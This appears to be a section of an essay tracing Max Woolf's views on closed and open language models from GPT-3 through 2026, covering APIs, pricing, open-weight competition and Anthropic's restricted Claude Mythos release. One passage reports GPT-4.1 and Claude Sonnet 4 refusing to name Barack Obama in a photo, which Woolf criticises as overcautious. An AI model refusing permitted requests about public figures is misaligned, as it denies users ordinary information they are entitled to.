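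Propagandists did eventually adopt language models. In *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Morgan Wack and colleagues studied a website with ties to Russia that began using AI in 2023 to help produce its articles. Afterwards the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. The main gain was therefore in volume, as OpenAI had feared in 2019. Woolf's prediction was only about GPT-2, so this does not refute it, but the joke is a poor guide to later models.

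## Woolf on closed and open models after GPT-2, 2020 to 2026

OpenAI described GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, in a paper in May 2020 but did not release its weights. The model had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as the largest GPT-2. OpenAI had published the full GPT-2 weights after a nine-month delay, but it offered GPT-3 only through an API, which let users' programs send text to OpenAI's servers and receive the output. Users needed an invitation at first, and OpenAI planned to sell the service.

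GPT-3 would have been too large for the hobbyists who used gpt-2-simple to run, even if OpenAI had published the weights. At 4 bytes per parameter, the weights take up 700GB, about 44 times the memory of the largest GPU in Google's free notebooks. Publishing them would have helped companies and universities with their own servers much more than the people Woolf wrote his tools for.

### Woolf's objections to GPT-3

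OpenAI invited Woolf to the trial, and he wrote about the results in July 2020. He gave GPT-3 his own tweets to imitate and estimated that 30 to 40% of the new ones were funny enough to use, compared with 5 to 10% for GPT-2. Woolf was the only judge, and the estimate covers only tweets. He thought a failure rate of 60 to 70% was far too high for a commercial product. If a programmer needs three slow attempts to get a usable piece of a web page, writing it by hand may be quicker.

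GPT-3 also needed no fine-tuning for this, because a user could put a few examples in the prompt and the model would continue in the same manner. This removed much of the reason to use gpt-2-simple, which existed to make fine-tuning easy.

Woolf's first objection to the API was that every customer used the same model. Companies usually set their machine learning apart by training on private data. GPT-3's customers could not yet do this, though Woolf noted that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, had hinted that the API would soon offer fine-tuning. A competitor could also work out a clever prompt from the results it produced. Customers did not know the price, how many requests they could send, how fast and reliable the service would be, or who would own the generated text. Woolf thought there were too many unknowns to even consider building a business on GPT-3.

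The model also produced racist and sexist text when Woolf prompted it with tweets by @dril, an edgy comic account, and he spent an enormous amount of time cleaning it up. Higher temperatures made the output more offensive. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter the output for every customer, which no one can do once people have downloaded the weights. But OpenAI had so far added its toxic text detector only to its website, so programmers who used the API had to filter the output themselves.

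Woolf thought OpenAI was unlikely to publish GPT-3's weights and expected continuing demand for "a more open text-generating model", so he did not consider GPT-2 obsolete. But he admitted that GPT-3's success had sapped his motivation to work on his own GPT-2 projects, which he now thought were impossible to market. He said he would gladly use GPT-3 at work and at home if the terms were reasonable.

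These complaints are about cost, control and customization. OpenAI could have addressed all of them by publishing prices, offering fine-tuning and improving its filter, without releasing any weights. Woolf did not argue that a company has a duty to publish its models.

### The test of GPT-J in 2021

An open alternative arrived within a year from EleutherAI, a research group building models like GPT-3 for anyone to download. One of them, GPT-J, had 6 billion parameters; GPT-3 had about 29 times as many. In June 2021, Woolf tried GPT-J on the prompts he had used for GPT-3. GPT-J did worse than GPT-3 on most of them, though still better than the largest GPT-2. The exception was computer code, which GPT-J wrote very well and GPT-3 had written very poorly.

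Woolf thought the training data was the likely cause. A language model learns to predict text like its training data, so training on many programs should make it better at continuing a program. EleutherAI trained GPT-J on The Pile, which included a large share of text from the programming sites GitHub and Stack Overflow. OpenAI trained GPT-3 mostly on Common Crawl, a collection of ordinary web pages. Woolf's explanation is plausible because the two models had roughly similar designs, and the difference in size should have favored GPT-3. Confirming it would have required training the same model on each collection.

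For the code tests, Woolf typed the first line of a function and a one-line description, then let GPT-J write the rest. When the function was supposed to check whether a word is a palindrome, the model often gave the standard answer, which compares the word with its reverse. Other attempts were longer and sometimes wrong; one compared only the first and last letters, so it would accept "abca". Woolf chose the published examples by hand but also posted the raw output. He did not score it, so his phrase "very well" describes his impression.

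GPT-J showed that a much smaller open model could beat a closed one at a particular task if its developers chose suitable data. It was still hard to run at home. Woolf found that it needed a TPU to generate text at a reasonable speed. EleutherAI's developers did, however, provide a free web demo and a notebook.

### Cheap commercial APIs

In 2020 Woolf called price the most important unknown. GPT-3 cost $0.06 per 1,000 tokens when it left its trial phase in 2021, and $0.02 after a cut in August 2022. On March 1, 2023, OpenAI opened an API for ChatGPT at $0.002 per 1,000 tokens, a tenth of GPT-3's price. Woolf (2023) had expected it to cost twice as much as GPT-3.

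Woolf had just spent a month and a lot of money training a new model to design Magic: The Gathering cards, the hobby that had first drawn him to text generation. He then got ChatGPT to design cards after about an hour's work on the instructions, which included one sample card. The API let customers adapt the model to a task by writing a system prompt, a set of standing rules for its answers, instead of training it.

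Woolf still saw risks in depending on someone else's API. The service could go down, as it had been doing more often, or OpenAI could raise the price. The model had no information about events after September 2021, and its content filters might be too strict for some uses. For these reasons he thought some companies would still benefit from training their own models, but he found it very hard to justify not starting with ChatGPT.

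In July 2020, Woolf had expected people to keep wanting an open alternative to closed models. By March 2023, he doubted that aitextgen, his successor to gpt-2-simple, still had a purpose. ChatGPT was better, and at its new price it cost about as much to use as a small model cost to host. Woolf said he would struggle to keep maintaining the package unless he found another niche for it.

### Open models as a fallback and a check on prices

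By 2025 Woolf regularly used closed models. In a May post, Woolf (2025) said he avoided the ChatGPT website and used APIs, where he could set the temperature and the system prompt. As a data scientist at the media company BuzzFeed, he used the API for Anthropic's Claude model to sort thousands of articles into new categories.

He also said that if OpenAI and every other provider collapsed, people could switch to open models such as Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1. He considered these models comparable to ChatGPT and called them "valid substitute goods". Specialized hosting companies could run them and make money on each request. Nobody can recall published weights, which was a reason for OpenAI to hold them back in 2019. In Woolf's example, this protects customers from losing the technology when a supplier fails.

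On August 5, 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) announced gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, the company's first language models with downloadable weights since GPT-2. OpenAI published both sizes that day, under a license that permits commercial use and modification. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the models as customizable and calls safety "foundational" to the company's approach to open models.

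A week later, Woolf (2025) included both in a test of whether ten models could count the b's in "blueberry". He quoted a wrong answer from the smaller one, which counted only one b, but did not comment on OpenAI's decision to publish the weights, there or, it appears, elsewhere. He ran the test through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one API, so he rented access even to the models he could have downloaded.

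In May 2026, Woolf made a stronger case for open models, based on competition. Woolf (2026) had noticed that DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open Chinese model, was among the most used on OpenRouter. Its list price was $0.10 per million input tokens, a twentieth of what ChatGPT's API had cost in 2023. Because its weights were public, 13 companies offered it on OpenRouter. DeepSeek's own service was the cheapest because of how it charged for repeated text. A program has to resend the whole conversation with each new message, and most providers store the part they have already processed and charge less to reuse it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google typically charged 10% of the normal price for this stored text, and most hosts of V4 Flash charged 20 to 50%. DeepSeek charged 2%, which brought the average input price down to $0.018 per million tokens.

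Woolf called the model "a microeconomic check against additional pricing shenanigans" by other AI companies. The lowest price came from a Chinese company that could train on customers' data, which he considered a legitimate concern. Customers could avoid this by paying more for another host. Open weights did not guarantee competition among hosts. Hy3, from the Chinese company Tencent, had only one host on OpenRouter, and Woolf suspected that its restrictive license had deterred other hosts.

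Woolf himself still paid for closed services. In May 2025 he had little desire to try coding agents, which write and test software with limited supervision. In a February 2026 post he wrote that experiments the previous November had made him more optimistic. By July, Woolf (2026) was paying $100 a month for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and thought its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, lived up to the hype.

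Woolf was annoyed by how OpenAI managed its usage limits. It had reset everyone's weekly allowance six times in two weeks with little warning, usually when he had at least half of his left, so he felt he had wasted what he had paid for. His explanation, which he called cynical, was that the resets keep heavy users from trying a competitor when their allowance runs out. In 2020 he had wanted to know the limits before relying on OpenAI's API, and six years later he still could not plan around the limits on an OpenAI service he relied on.

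### Limits imposed for safety

Woolf has written less about restrictions meant to prevent harm. In a July test, Woolf (2025) asked six models to name the people in photographs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would not identify Barack Obama. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and open models from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba did. Woolf was unhappy with the refusals because OpenAI's and Anthropic's privacy rules arguably do not cover public figures. He also did not rank the possible harm among the ten worst from language models.

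He did, however, see "a slippery slope". Nobody has defined how famous a person must be before a model may name them, and he worried that better and less restricted models would start to identify private people before anyone had prepared for it. None of the six models could name Woolf from his own profile picture. He accepted a reason to draw a line but objected to where the companies had drawn it. The test also shows that, like OpenAI with GPT-2, the two companies could achieve little by restricting their own models, because a user who wanted Obama's name could get it from any of the other four models.

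### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, which reminded many people of GPT-2. According to the student news site RubicOnline (2026), the model had found thousands of security flaws across all major operating systems and web browsers, and Anthropic gave access to more than 40 technology companies. The Hacker News user surprisetalk (2026) reposted a 2019 article about OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2. Some readers saw a familiar marketing trick, while others thought OpenAI had been right to pause over a model that marked a real change, and that Anthropic was right to do the same. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, took the skeptical view two months later, when Anthropic added safeguards and put the model on sale. One Hacker News reader objected to the comparison, arguing that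 OpenAI had only declined to publish weights. But OpenAI had also kept the public from using the full GPT-2 in any form. It had no API then, so opening the model to everyone meant giving up control of it for good. Anthropic could sell access while keeping the weights, and could still add safeguards or withdraw the model, so its later release is weak evidence that the original warning was false.

On June 9, 2026, in another Hacker News discussion of GPT-2, Woolf wrote that caution about the model's larger versions had been "more fair" in 2019, because nobody yet knew what convincing machine-written text would lead to. By 2026 people understood the social effects of language models better, so he thought it fairer to call Anthropic's warning about Mythos "a marketing gimmick". This is his most direct known judgment on OpenAI's caution, and it is favorable. But he made it seven years later, in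 a comparison with Anthropic, and did not discuss the order or timing of the releases.

His reasoning applies better to GPT-2 than to Mythos. Years of experience with machine-written text are little help in judging the danger of a model that finds flaws in software. Anthropic could also point to actual flaws, whereas OpenAI's fears in February 2019 were mostly conjecture. A company can still exploit a real danger for publicity, and Woolf edited his comment to clarify that he was calling the declaration of danger a gimmick.
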